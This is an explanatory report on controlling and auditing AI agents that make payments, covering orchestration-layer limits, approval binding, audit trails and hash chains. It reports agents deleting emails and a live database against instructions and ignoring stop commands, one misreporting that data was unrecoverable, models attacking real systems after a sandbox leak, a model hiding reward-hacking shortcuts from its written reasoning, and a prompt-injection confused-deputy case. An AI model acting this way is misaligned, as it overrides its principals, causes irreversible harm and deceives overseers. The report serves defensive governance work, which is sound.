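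These arguments support different reviewers for different actions by an invoice agent. An automated reviewer can handle a $40 stationery bill that matches its purchase order, because a person would add little and an error would cost little. A new bank account or a disputed invoice should go to someone with authority over it. Anthropic similarly wrote in March that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

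The harder cases are ordinary actions under vague instructions, such as payments an agent makes after a manager tells it to "sort out the Acme account". It makes more sense to ask the manager once, before the work starts, which invoices she means than to ask her to approve each payment. Yang and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the limits are uncertain, but they did not measure how often an agent would have to interrupt people to ask.

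A firm also cannot count on the automated reviewer to send the right cases to a person. In OpenAI's example, users saw only 3 of the 720 requests, and the reviewer had already refused all 3. If any of the 713 approvals was a mistake, nobody had a chance to stop it. A firm that wants a person to decide on every change of bank details needs a separate rule that sends those changes to someone, whatever the reviewer concludes.

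## Orchestration as the place where limits are enforced

A rule that sends every change of bank details to a clerk works only if the agent cannot get around it. The orchestration layer, which is software outside the model, has to enforce that rule. "Orchestration" has other meanings, though, and a product sold under that name may not enforce any rules.

Programmers often use "orchestration" to mean coordinating several agents. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a central coordinator that hands subtasks to workers and combines their results. In an older sense, the word means running a business process across systems and people. Temporal, a company that makes software for such processes, gives purchase orders, expense reports and contract signing as examples in its guide *Approval Pattern*. Vendors also sell "orchestration platforms", on which a company builds,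 connects and monitors all its agents.

The coordinator in the first sense may itself be a language model. If it tells a worker agent to pay no more than $10,000, the worker can still submit a payment of $50,000. Governance depends on whether software would block the $50,000 payment even if every model involved tried to make it.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue says the instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses the earlier conversation to fit within what the model can read at once, and her instruction was lost. This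 is her own diagnosis, but it is plausible and would explain why the problem didn't appear in the test.

Her attempts to stop the agent also failed. Over about three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued, and she had to run to the computer where the agent was working. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". Her approval rule and her stop commands were both text for the model to read, and no other software blocked the deletions.

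In a similar failure in July 2025, an agent from the programming company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software companies, was trying it out. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent later said that it had panicked, but this is weak evidence about the cause, since it also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, and he then restored it.

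Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating agents' development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, regardless of what the agent has read or forgotten.

Anthropic's own tests went wrong because everyone believed the test environment was separated from the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security exercises. In these exercises, a model was asked to find hidden information on a fictional target's computer and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the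 fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

Anthropic then replayed parts of these runs with altered text. Opus 4.7 proceeded much less often when the text contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Wording therefore affects what a model does, but not reliably enough to serve as a limit. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, though it also argues that a model should behave well when other safeguards fail.

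These models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an invoice agent would misbehave. The mistake in the setup is more relevant to an ordinary firm. One incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. A firm that believes its agent cannot pay an unapproved account should test this by attempting a small forbidden payment with the agent's own credentials.

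Real barriers can also fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had just disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. A firm therefore needs more than one barrier between an agent and the firm's money.

### Identity and permissions

The orchestration layer must identify which agent is making each request. If the invoice agent logs in as a clerk, it gains all her permissions, its payments appear to the bank under her name, and the firm cannot block it without locking her out too. Giving each agent its own account avoids these problems. The layer should also store the account's password or access key and attach it only when running a tool call. The model then never receives the password or key, so a planted instruction cannot make the model reveal it.

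Each account should have only the permissions its job requires. The invoice agent has to read invoices and purchase orders and propose payments, but it doesn't need to edit suppliers' bank details. Anthropic's Claude Code offers two ways to forbid something. A rule against a whole tool hides the tool from the model, while a rule against some uses leaves the tool available and blocks the matching calls. Hiding the tool is safer when the agent never needs it, because nobody has to foresee every way of misusing it.

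*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* recommends nesting an agent's limits. A program runs in an isolated area with restricted file access, then restricted network access, then a cap on requests, and finally a cap on budget. If one limit fails, the outer ones still limit the damage. But tighter limits also make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that cannot write to suppliers has to pass every missing purchase order to a person.

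### The order of the rules

Within those permissions, rules decide what happens to each tool call. A common scheme checks them in the order deny, allow, ask, so a person sees only the actions that no rule has blocked or allowed. Docker's *Permissions*, the guide to a tool for running agents, describes this order, while Claude Code checks "ask" before "allow".

The difference matters when an action matches two rules. Suppose the firm allows payments to suppliers it has used for more than a year, but requires a clerk's approval for any payment to an account that changed in the last 30 days. The $48,000 invoice from the first example matches both rules, because it names a long-standing supplier but gives new bank details. Under Docker's order the payment goes out immediately, while under Claude Code's it waits for a clerk. To get the same protection under Docker's order, the firm would have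 to limit the "allow" rule to accounts that have not changed in the last 30 days.

In Docker's tool, users can also override the "ask" rules an agent's author wrote by choosing a more permissive mode, but "deny" rules hold in every mode. "Deny" rules in Anthropic's kit for building agents likewise block a tool even in the mode that skips all prompts. Anything that must never happen therefore belongs in a "deny" rule.

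The firm also has to decide what happens when an action matches no rule. Docker offers a "restricted" mode for unattended agents, which allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks everything else without requesting approval. An invoice agent could use this mode overnight, when nobody is there to approve its actions.

Rules are weakest when they match the wording of a command. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, does not stop "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such rules are not a security boundary around a program. Docker gives a similar warning about its permissions, because they run in the user's software, and recommends an isolated environment for agents that a firm does not trust. A payment rule can be much firmer, because the orchestration layer can read the account and amount from separate fields of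 the request. This holds only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank, such as a browser logged in to the bank's website.

### Spending limits, time limits and stopping

The orchestration layer must keep an accurate running total for a spending limit, even when several requests arrive together. Suppose the daily limit is $100,000 and the agent has spent $90,000 when it proposes two payments of $8,000 in the same second. If the layer compares each payment only with the amount already spent, both pass and the total reaches $106,000. It has to reserve the first $8,000 before it checks the second payment, and cancel the reservation if the clerk refuses the first.

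Time limits stop an agent that keeps trying. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. An invoice agent that normally needs six passes through its loop could halt after 20, with little loss to the firm.

A stop control has to work even if the model doesn't cooperate, unlike Yue's messages. Pressing it should make the orchestration layer refuse all further tool calls, disable the agent's account and cancel payments that have not yet left. It should do the same for any agents the stopped one started. Whoever is on duty has to be able to reach it, ideally from a phone. No stop control can recall money the bank has already sent, so a fast agent still needs spending limits.

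### One payment from proposal to record

Suppose the agent proposes to pay a regular supplier's $12,000 invoice, and the firm's rules require any payment over $10,000 to be held. The request passes through a fixed series of states, and software outside the model controls each transition.

| State | What happens | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent submits the invoice number, bank account and amount | Checked |
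| Checked | Software applies the rules and compares the request with the purchase order | Waiting; or approved or refused by a rule |
| Waiting | The layer saves the task and asks a clerk | Approved, refused or expired |
| Approved | The layer stores the decision with the exact account and amount, then checks the facts again | Executed, or back to checked |
| Refused or expired | The layer closes the request and tells the agent why | Recorded |
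| Executed | The bank accepts the payment | Recorded |
| Recorded | The outcome joins the audit trail, which already holds the earlier steps | End |

An approver may not answer for days, and the computer running the agent may restart in the meantime, so the orchestration layer saves the task's progress to a database and shuts the agent down while it waits. Temporal's *Reliable document approvals with human-in-the-loop workflows* explains that a waiting process uses no computing power, because a server stores it and resumes it when a decision or a deadline arrives. The saved data also needs protection, and OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* advises developers to avoid putting secrets in it.

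An approval request expires if its deadline passes, and silence must never count as approval. One of Temporal's examples alerts a manager after the first deadline, waits another 24 hours and then rejects the request. An approval that arrives after the final deadline should have no effect, and the agent should have to resubmit the payment.

**Binding.** The clerk approves $12,000 to one account, so her approval must not work for $21,000 or for a different account. Payment law already requires something similar when people approve their own online payments. Under Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a regulation Britain retained from EU law, the payer's authentication code is specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. The European Banking Authority describes the same requirement in EU law. These rules do not cover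 agents, but a firm can copy the method. The orchestration layer stores the account number and amount with the clerk's decision, and compares them with the payment just before sending it.

If the orchestration layer stores only the supplier's name, someone who changes that supplier's bank details after the approval can redirect the money. Storing a request number is not enough either if the request's contents can change while its number stays the same. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* accepts a decision only if its number matches that of the pending request, so the developer also has to prevent edits to the request.

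While a payment request is paused over a weekend, the facts behind it may change even if the request does not. Another agent may pay the same invoice, or a manager may cancel the purchase order. LangChain, whose LangGraph software runs agents as a series of steps, advises developers to read these facts again after a long pause. If the account or amount has changed, the payment needs a new approval. Docker applies this principle to tool calls. If other software rewrites the details of a call during its checks, the mandatory checks and permission rules run again, and an earlier approval does not count if confirmation is requested again.

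Suppose the orchestration layer sends an approved payment and the connection breaks before the bank replies. If the layer sends the payment again, the firm may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the supplier may get nothing. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the layer creates and saves before its first attempt and sends with every attempt. The bank treats all requests with the same key as one payment. If the bank doesn't support these keys, the layer has to find out whether the first payment went through before it tries again.

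The label protects against a repeated message, but not against an agent that proposes paying the same invoice twice, because the second proposal would get a new label. The layer also needs a rule allowing only one active or completed payment per invoice.

When an agent's payment fails, earlier steps may already have succeeded. The agent may have reserved part of the budget, marked the invoice as paid and emailed the supplier. Software engineers handle this with the saga pattern, which pairs each step with one that compensates for it. If the bank rejects the payment, the orchestration layer works backwards, sending the supplier a correction, reopening the invoice and releasing the budget.

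Emails and payments are hard to undo, so such steps should come as late as possible. For example, an agent should email a supplier only after the bank confirms the payment. Compensating steps, which undo earlier ones, also need their own permissions. An agent that can reopen any invoice to undo a step could reopen one that the firm has already paid.

### How three frameworks pause an agent

Developers rarely write all of this themselves. Agent frameworks provide the pause and the saved state, but they differ in what they leave to the developer.

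| | LangGraph | Temporal | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the pause | A command that the developer places in a step | A waiting point in the process | A setting on a tool, which can depend on the details of the call |
| If nobody answers | It waits indefinitely | It follows the developer's timeout, usually to rejection or escalation | It stays paused until the application resumes it |
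| After the answer | The whole step runs again from its beginning | The process continues past the waiting point | The run continues from the interrupted point |
| A mistake to avoid | Taking an action before the pause in the same step | Accepting a decision without checking who sent it | Using "always approve" for a tool that makes payments |

When someone answers an approval request in LangGraph, the step that paused for it starts again from the beginning. If that step creates a supplier record, pauses for approval and then pays, the agent may create a second record. LangChain advises developers to put actions such as creating the record after the pause or in a separate step, or to write them so that repeating them changes nothing.

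Temporal covers deadlines most completely, but the basic example in *Approval Pattern* accepts any decision and approver name it receives. Temporal tells developers to verify the approver's permissions themselves. If a firm copied the example without adding this check, anyone able to send a message to the approval step could approve an action.

In OpenAI's framework, a reviewer can approve a single call or approve the same tool for the rest of the run. A clerk who picks the second option for a $40 payment also approves any later payment in that run, whatever its amount or account, unless another control stops it. Because this approval isn't tied to a specific payment, a firm should remove the option for payments. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets developers mark particular functions as always requiring approval.

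Software updates can also disrupt requests that wait a long time. If the firm changes the agent's software on Saturday, a task saved on Friday may no longer work with the new version. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each paused task and keeping the old version of the software available for that task. A simpler policy for payments would be to let pending requests expire before an update and have the agent propose them again afterward.

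### When one agent hands work to another

An invoice agent may pass part of its work to a second agent, for example to find out whether the goods arrived. The second agent should receive only those permissions that the first one has and that the subtask needs. It could read delivery records but not pay anything, even though the first agent can propose payments. If the second agent passes work to a third, the permissions should narrow again. The same applies to budgets, so an agent with $50,000 left to spend cannot give $20,000 to each of three others.

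Frameworks do not do all of this automatically. In Docker's tool, a delegated agent inherits the safety mode of the session that started it. This prevents it from escaping a strict mode, but if the user chose the mode that allows everything, the delegated agent gets that mode too, even for a task that only involves reading. The developer has to remove any tools the delegated agent doesn't need.

When an agent delegates work in OpenAI's framework, a person may have to approve both the use of the second agent and, later, that agent's individual tool calls. Both kinds of request appear in the main run, so the clerk does not have to watch several queues. Her approval for a second agent to look into a disputed invoice does not authorise the agent to pay it, so the payment request must still reach her.

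Permissions can also widen by accident when one agent asks another with more permissions for help. Suppose one agent reads incoming email and cannot make payments, while another can. A hidden instruction in an email leads the first agent to ask the second for a payment. If the orchestration layer checks only whether the second agent may pay, the request succeeds. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The layer can prevent it by passing along the identity of whoever started the request and allowing only what every agent in the chain may do.

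All of this assumes that one firm controls every agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes this "singular governance" from two looser arrangements. In federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure without a central authority.

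Suppose the supplier has its own billing agent, which writes to the firm's invoice agent to dispute a deduction. The firm cannot set the billing agent's permissions, stop it or inspect its records. If the billing agent reports that a manager at the supplier approved a new bank account, the firm's software cannot confirm this unless both companies share a trusted system for identities and approvals. The companies also have different aims, since the supplier may have set up its agent to collect money as early as possible. Undoing a mistake now requires the supplier's consent too.

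The firm can still treat every message from the other agent as unverified, limit what its own agents may pay, and have a clerk confirm new bank details by phone. A contract or a shared platform could add common rules on identity, records and refunds. In an open environment, the firm may know nothing reliable about the other agent, so it makes sense to allow only actions that would be acceptable if that agent were fraudulent.

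### What the layer costs

If every payment passes through one layer, a failure there affects every payment. A layer that "fails closed" blocks all actions when it breaks, while one that "fails open" lets them through unchecked. The invoice firm handles 125 invoices an hour and loses an average of $25 on each unchecked invoice, so an hour of failing open would cost about $3,125. Failing closed is cheaper as long as the delay costs less than $25 per invoice, which is likely for an hour but less certain for a week. In a long outage, staff need a way to make urgent payments by hand.

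An attacker who takes over the orchestration layer may gain every agent's access keys and the power to change the agents' rules. The bank should therefore enforce some limits of its own, such as a daily maximum or a list of permitted accounts. These would still apply if the layer were attacked or misconfigured, at least if no single person can change both the bank's limits and the layer's.

Relying on one vendor has a similar drawback. If a firm moved its rules from Claude Code to Docker without rewriting them for Docker's order, some payments would no longer wait for approval, including the $48,000 one. Saved tasks may not move at all, since even an update to the same product can leave them unusable. A firm could catch many such errors by writing down the intended result for about 50 test payments and running them after every change of product or version. Limits kept at the bank or in the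 accounting system do not have to move.

The orchestration layer also can't limit agents that don't run through it. An employee might run something like OpenClaw on her own computer and connect it to the company's email. A policy against such agents is only an instruction to employees, and like an instruction to an agent, it may not be followed.

A firm can instead enforce the limit in the system that holds the money or data. If the bank accepts payments only from the orchestration layer's account, an agent on someone's laptop cannot pay an invoice. The email system can similarly refuse connections from unapproved programs. These controls don't catch an agent that works through an employee's browser after she has logged in, because the bank or email server may be unable to tell its actions from hers. For large payments, requiring a second approval on a separate device would still stop the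 agent, provided it cannot use that device too.

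## Audit trails and what they can prove

Suppose a supplier complains in November that it never received a payment due in September, and the firm finds that its invoice agent sent the money to a different account. The firm needs to know what the agent did, whether the payment followed its rules and who allowed it. An outsider can work this out from the record only if the agent is auditable.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability from accountability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system followed policy and who is responsible if it did not. Auditing is the reconstruction of events from trustworthy evidence. Auditability is the property of a system that makes auditing possible, and a firm has to build it in before anything goes wrong.

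An agent can keep logs and still not be auditable. A log is any stored record of events, and programmers mostly write logs to find faults in software. An entry such as "payment tool called: success" is enough to confirm that the tool works, but an auditor also needs the amount, the account and the approval. Live monitoring, which engineers often call observability, lets an operator follow a system while it runs, but the data collected may leave out approvals, and someone may be able to edit that data later.

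An agent's explanation gives its reason for an action, for example that an invoice matched its purchase order. The explanation can be false even if the log is complete. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) accept that explanations and logs can support an audit, but only if they match what the system did and someone has the power to act on them.

### Five properties of an auditable agent

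Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor has to reach and work back to five properties that a system needs.

| Property | The auditor's question | How an invoice record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a payment without the amount or account |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits a first attempt that a rule blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It lacks the date when the bank details last changed |
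| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It identifies the agent that paid, but not who asked it to |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator can edit it unnoticed |

The paper measures action recoverability in two ways, because a record can include every action and still lack necessary details. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that the record contains for those actions. If the invoice agent makes 1,000 payments, and the log lists them all but includes only two of eight necessary fields for each, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

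Lifecycle coverage concerns the steps around an action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sends an email that a person has approved. The record omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version and that the agent then changed the text and tried again. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary email from a successful attempt to get around the policy.

An auditor who checks a record against a rule may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the record lacks the information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that one missing field is enough to leave a rule undecidable, however many events the log holds. The invoice firm requires approval for any payment to an account that changed in the last 30 days. If no entry includes the date of the last change, nobody can check this rule for any of the day's 1,000 payments. The proof covers only rules that software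 can check mechanically. It does not cover a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer, because applying that rule takes judgement even with a perfect record.

Responsibility attribution requires linking each action back through every agent involved to the person who started the task. If an email agent sends a payment agent a request to pay an invoice, an entry that identifies only the payment agent doesn't show where the request came from. The other properties depend on evidence integrity, because a detailed record proves little if someone could have rewritten it.

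To count as auditable, a system must reach a minimum level on all five properties, so a detailed log still fails if anyone can edit it. The paper leaves each firm to set the minimum levels and gives no guidance on how to do so.

### How existing systems measure up

Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier works on evaluating, controlling and auditing AI systems against the five properties and found that none covered all five. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected. Only two of the surveyed approaches protected records against undetected changes. The comparison describes research proposals better than the products that firms buy, because Nian and colleagues judged each work by what its paper specifies or implements and did not examine any commercial systems.

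Their evidence about working software is indirect. The group's scanner reported 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, and 64% of these involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such tools may produce unreliable records, but the scan did not cover the records. The count may also be too high. When the group ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

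The paper makes a stronger case that good records take little time to produce. Aegis, another of the group's programs, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a protected record of the call and the decision. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, whereas a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The records directly supported every property except responsibility attribution. They fell short there because they identified the immediate agent and session but not the whole chain behind a request. The paper does not include a complete audit of any deployed system.

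Rebuilding a missing record afterwards works much less well. The group tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which passage. With all agent identifiers removed, the method attributed text to the right agent in only about 22% to 24% of cases. The tests involved four to six agents, so random guessing would be right about 17% to 25% of the time. Other methods scored below 5%, which suggests that the measure requires more than picking one agent from the group. Even so, these results are too weak to justify blaming anyone for a payment.

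### What to record

The audit trail should begin before the agent acts. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, recommend recording an agent's objectives, permissions, settings and policies at the start, then its actions, tool use and any human approvals or corrections. For the $12,000 payment that the orchestration layer held for approval, the full record might look like this:

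| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Who asked | M. Osei, accounts manager, at 08:55 on 16 November 2026 |
| Parent task | "Process today's invoices", task 0412 |
| Agent and model | Invoice agent 2; exact model version; version 14 of its instructions |
| Inputs | Invoice 7731, purchase order 2290 and the supplier's record, as the agent read them |
| Tool call and arguments | Submit payment: $12,000, account ending 4471, invoice 7731 |
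| Rule applied | Rule 7, version 3: hold payments above $10,000 |
| Approver | D. Ruiz, clerk; opened the request at 09:30:05 and approved it at 09:31:40 |
| What the approver saw | Saved copy of the screen, with the amount, account, date of the last bank change and total paid to the account that day |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment at 09:32:05; bank's reference number |

The firm needs to record which versions of the model, instructions and rules the agent used, because any of them may change between September and November. An investigator who reads the current rule could wrongly conclude that the agent broke it. The inputs have to be copies of what the agent read, since the supplier's record may change before anyone checks it.

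Inputs also include anything the agent saved for itself earlier. Nian and colleagues found an add-on for OpenClaw that told the agent to change a memory file that influences its behaviour in later sessions. An invoice agent with such a file could act in November on a false note from September, so the firm has to record changes to the file too.

Published examples of agent logs often leave out important fields. Cheng and colleagues show a sample log from an email agent waiting for approval, which includes the model's name and the rule that triggered the request, but not the email's text or what the approver would see. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) calls for logging tool calls with their parameters, but its code sample stores the time, session, function name and phase of each call without the parameters. A log produced by that code would show that the agent made a payment but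 not to whom. Both examples are short illustrations rather than finished products, but developers tend to copy them.

The trail also needs entries for steps that did not happen. If a $40 payment has no approval entry, an auditor cannot tell whether the rules required no approval or the software failed to record one. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. For the $40 payment, the orchestration layer could record "no approval required under rule 7".

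### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and a good hash function gives a completely different one if a single letter changes. In a hash chain, software stores each entry with a fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.

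In a toy version with two-digit fingerprints, software turns each entry's text into a number. It then multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits as the new fingerprint. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Event | Entry's number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent proposes the payment | 41 | 3 × 0 + 41 = 41 | 41 |
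| 2 | Ruiz approves it | 17 | 3 × 41 + 17 = 140 | 40 |
| 3 | The layer sends it to the bank | 68 | 3 × 40 + 68 = 188 | 88 |
| 4 | The bank accepts it | 25 | 3 × 88 + 25 = 289 | 89 |

After the supplier complains, someone changes the approver in entry 2 from Ruiz to Osei, which changes the entry's number from 17 to 52. An auditor who recalculates the fingerprint gets 3 × 41 + 52 = 175, which gives 75, but the log still holds 40. She knows that entry 2 or its fingerprint has changed.

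The person could replace the 40 with 75 to hide this. But entry 3's fingerprint depends on entry 2's, so the auditor calculates 3 × 75 + 68 = 293, or 93, while the log shows 88. If the person corrects that too, entry 4's fingerprint should be 04, but the log shows 89. To change an old entry without being detected, the person therefore has to recalculate every later fingerprint.

The toy function is easy to cheat because an entry with the number 117 has the same fingerprint as one with 17. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

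### What a hash chain cannot reveal

Whoever controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints almost instantly. In the toy example, the rebuilt chain runs 41, 75, 93, 04 and contains no errors. An auditor can detect the change only if she has a copy of the original last fingerprint, 89, from somewhere the person could not reach. The firm could send its latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every hour. The auditor would learn nothing about the payments from it, but could later use it to check that nobody had rewritten the earlier records.

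The copy also protects against someone removing the end of the log. If entry 4 disappears, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain, so the chain alone wouldn't reveal the removal. Entries written after the last copy lack this protection. At 125 invoices an hour and four entries each, an hourly copy leaves up to 500 entries open to change.

Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries without detection. At level 1, the storage only accepts additions, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain. At level 3, the system also signs its entries with a secret key, so outsiders can check them without relying on the firm's system. Someone who controls the log and has the key can still rebuild the chain and sign it again. The firm should therefore keep the key away from the log's administrators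 and still send the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

Protection against editing has to start when the software writes the log entry. If anyone could edit the log in September and the firm signs it in November, the signature shows only that nothing has changed since November.

Fingerprints cannot reveal an action that was never logged. If an agent pays an invoice through a browser that the orchestration layer does not control, the chain stays valid because it has no entry for the payment. To find such gaps, the firm has to compare the log with a record that someone else keeps. Every payment on the bank's statement should match one entry in the audit trail, and the firm should investigate any that doesn't. For emails and database changes, the firm would need separate records from the email server and the database.

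A chain also protects false entries in the same way as true ones. If the software writes "approved by Ruiz" whenever anyone at her desk clicks the button, the fingerprints will protect that entry even when someone else clicked.

### Why an agent's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Yu recommends recording this reasoning to show "why the agent decided to act", and Cheng and colleagues also include it in their records. This record may well be useful, but the same model that chose the action also generated the text, and the text can leave out what influenced the choice.

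Developers train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

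Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the model failed to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts in its reasoning at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The model had learned to write less about shortcuts without taking fewer of them. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the scoring process, the frequency of these words stayed about the same, so penalizing the model based on its reasoning probably caused the drop.

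This was one small training run, and Google did not use it for any production model, so the percentages don't measure how often a commercial invoice agent omits its real reasons. But a firm that buys a model rarely knows what pressures training put on the model's written reasoning. The model in this run also left out about one shortcut in nine at the start, before the penalty had its full effect.

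An investigator can still use the agent's reasoning as a lead. If the agent wrote that an invoice contained a request to change bank details, she can open the invoice and check. The record should label the reasoning as the agent's account and keep it separate from facts that other software recorded.

Investigators can better test what caused an action by changing the suspected cause and running the agent again, as Anthropic did with parts of its cybersecurity incidents. Suppose the invoice agent changed a supplier's bank details and wrote only that it was "updating an outdated record". The investigator finds a hidden line in the invoice. She runs the agent in a test copy of the system, 20 times with the original invoice and 20 times with the line removed. If the agent changes the details in 18 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the line almost certainly influenced the change,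 even though the agent never mentioned it in its reasoning.

She needs many runs because a model can respond differently to the same text. She also needs the saved inputs and access to the same model version. If the provider has withdrawn that version, a test on its replacement shows only how the replacement behaves.

### Responsibility when a person approved the action

The record of the $12,000 payment identifies Ruiz as the approver. If the payment was fraudulent, a manager would need more than a valid record of her approval to tell whether she could have prevented the loss. The record shows that she spent 95 seconds on the request, but not whether her queue left her enough time to call the supplier.

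Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people misattribute responsibility to a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. Such a zone may arise by accident or by design.

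Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and the press coverage that followed. The Observer column *Moral crumple zones* lists the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of an Air France airliner among them, and adds the case of the safety driver of an Uber test car. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. An approver is in a similar position when the screen reads "supplier verified" but the software has checked only the supplier's name.

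Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that the evidence shows people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies create a false sense of security, help to justify the use of flawed algorithms and shift blame from institutions to front-line staff. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case.

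One reply is that people's performance depends heavily on the conditions. The experiment on approval displays supports this, as volunteers approved less than half as many harmful requests with the best display as with the plain prompt. Jenkins and colleagues hold that oversight can be effective under much the same conditions that make an approval a real decision, if there are also procedures for escalating and correcting problems. They add that agents make all of these conditions harder to meet, because the important event may be in an earlier tool call or in records that another company controls.

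This reply weakens Green's general pessimism more than his proposal, which allows human oversight where evidence supports it. Under the proposal, the invoice firm could count Ruiz as a safeguard only after measuring how many bad invoices she stops. That seems reasonable, and the seeded invoices described earlier provide such a measurement. Public review has no obvious equivalent inside a private firm, although an outside auditor could examine the evidence.

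Elish's idea has a limit, because some approvers have the time, information and authority to refuse and still approve carelessly. Treating every approver as a victim of the system would leave nobody responsible for those approvals. The firm has to distinguish careless approvers from those who lacked the means to refuse, and it cannot do that from a record containing only a name and a time.

If two clerks each approve a fraudulent payment of $48,000, a saved copy of the screen, the time spent and the position in the queue show how their situations differed. Suppose the first clerk saw a warning that the account had changed two days earlier, had ten minutes and was handling her fifth request of the day. She should answer for ignoring the warning. If the second saw only "Pay invoice 883" and was handling her 240th request, the managers who chose the display and the workload are mainly responsible.

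*Auditable Agents* measures responsibility attribution by checking whether the record identifies everyone in the chain from the person who started the task to the program that carried it out. Both payments could score perfectly, so the measure would not distinguish between them. Knowing who took part is not enough to decide who should answer for the result. To support that decision, the trail also has to identify the people who set the agent's limits, designed the approval screen and decided how many requests each clerk receives, possibly months before the payment.

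### Full records and data protection

Records that help an auditor can also harm the people they describe. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because storing user identities, details of interactions and selected content makes a system accountable but can also amount to surveillance. One of their examples is a medical agent, whose errors could be catastrophic and whose audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. Their paper reports the conclusions of 30 experts who met in Valencia in March 2026, so it offers informed opinion rather than tests of particular methods.

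Invoices are less sensitive, but one from a self-employed supplier may include a home address and bank account details. If the firm saves the invoice, the agent's inputs and a copy of the approver's screen, it holds the same personal data three times. Data protection law generally requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, while other laws require them to keep some records for fixed periods.

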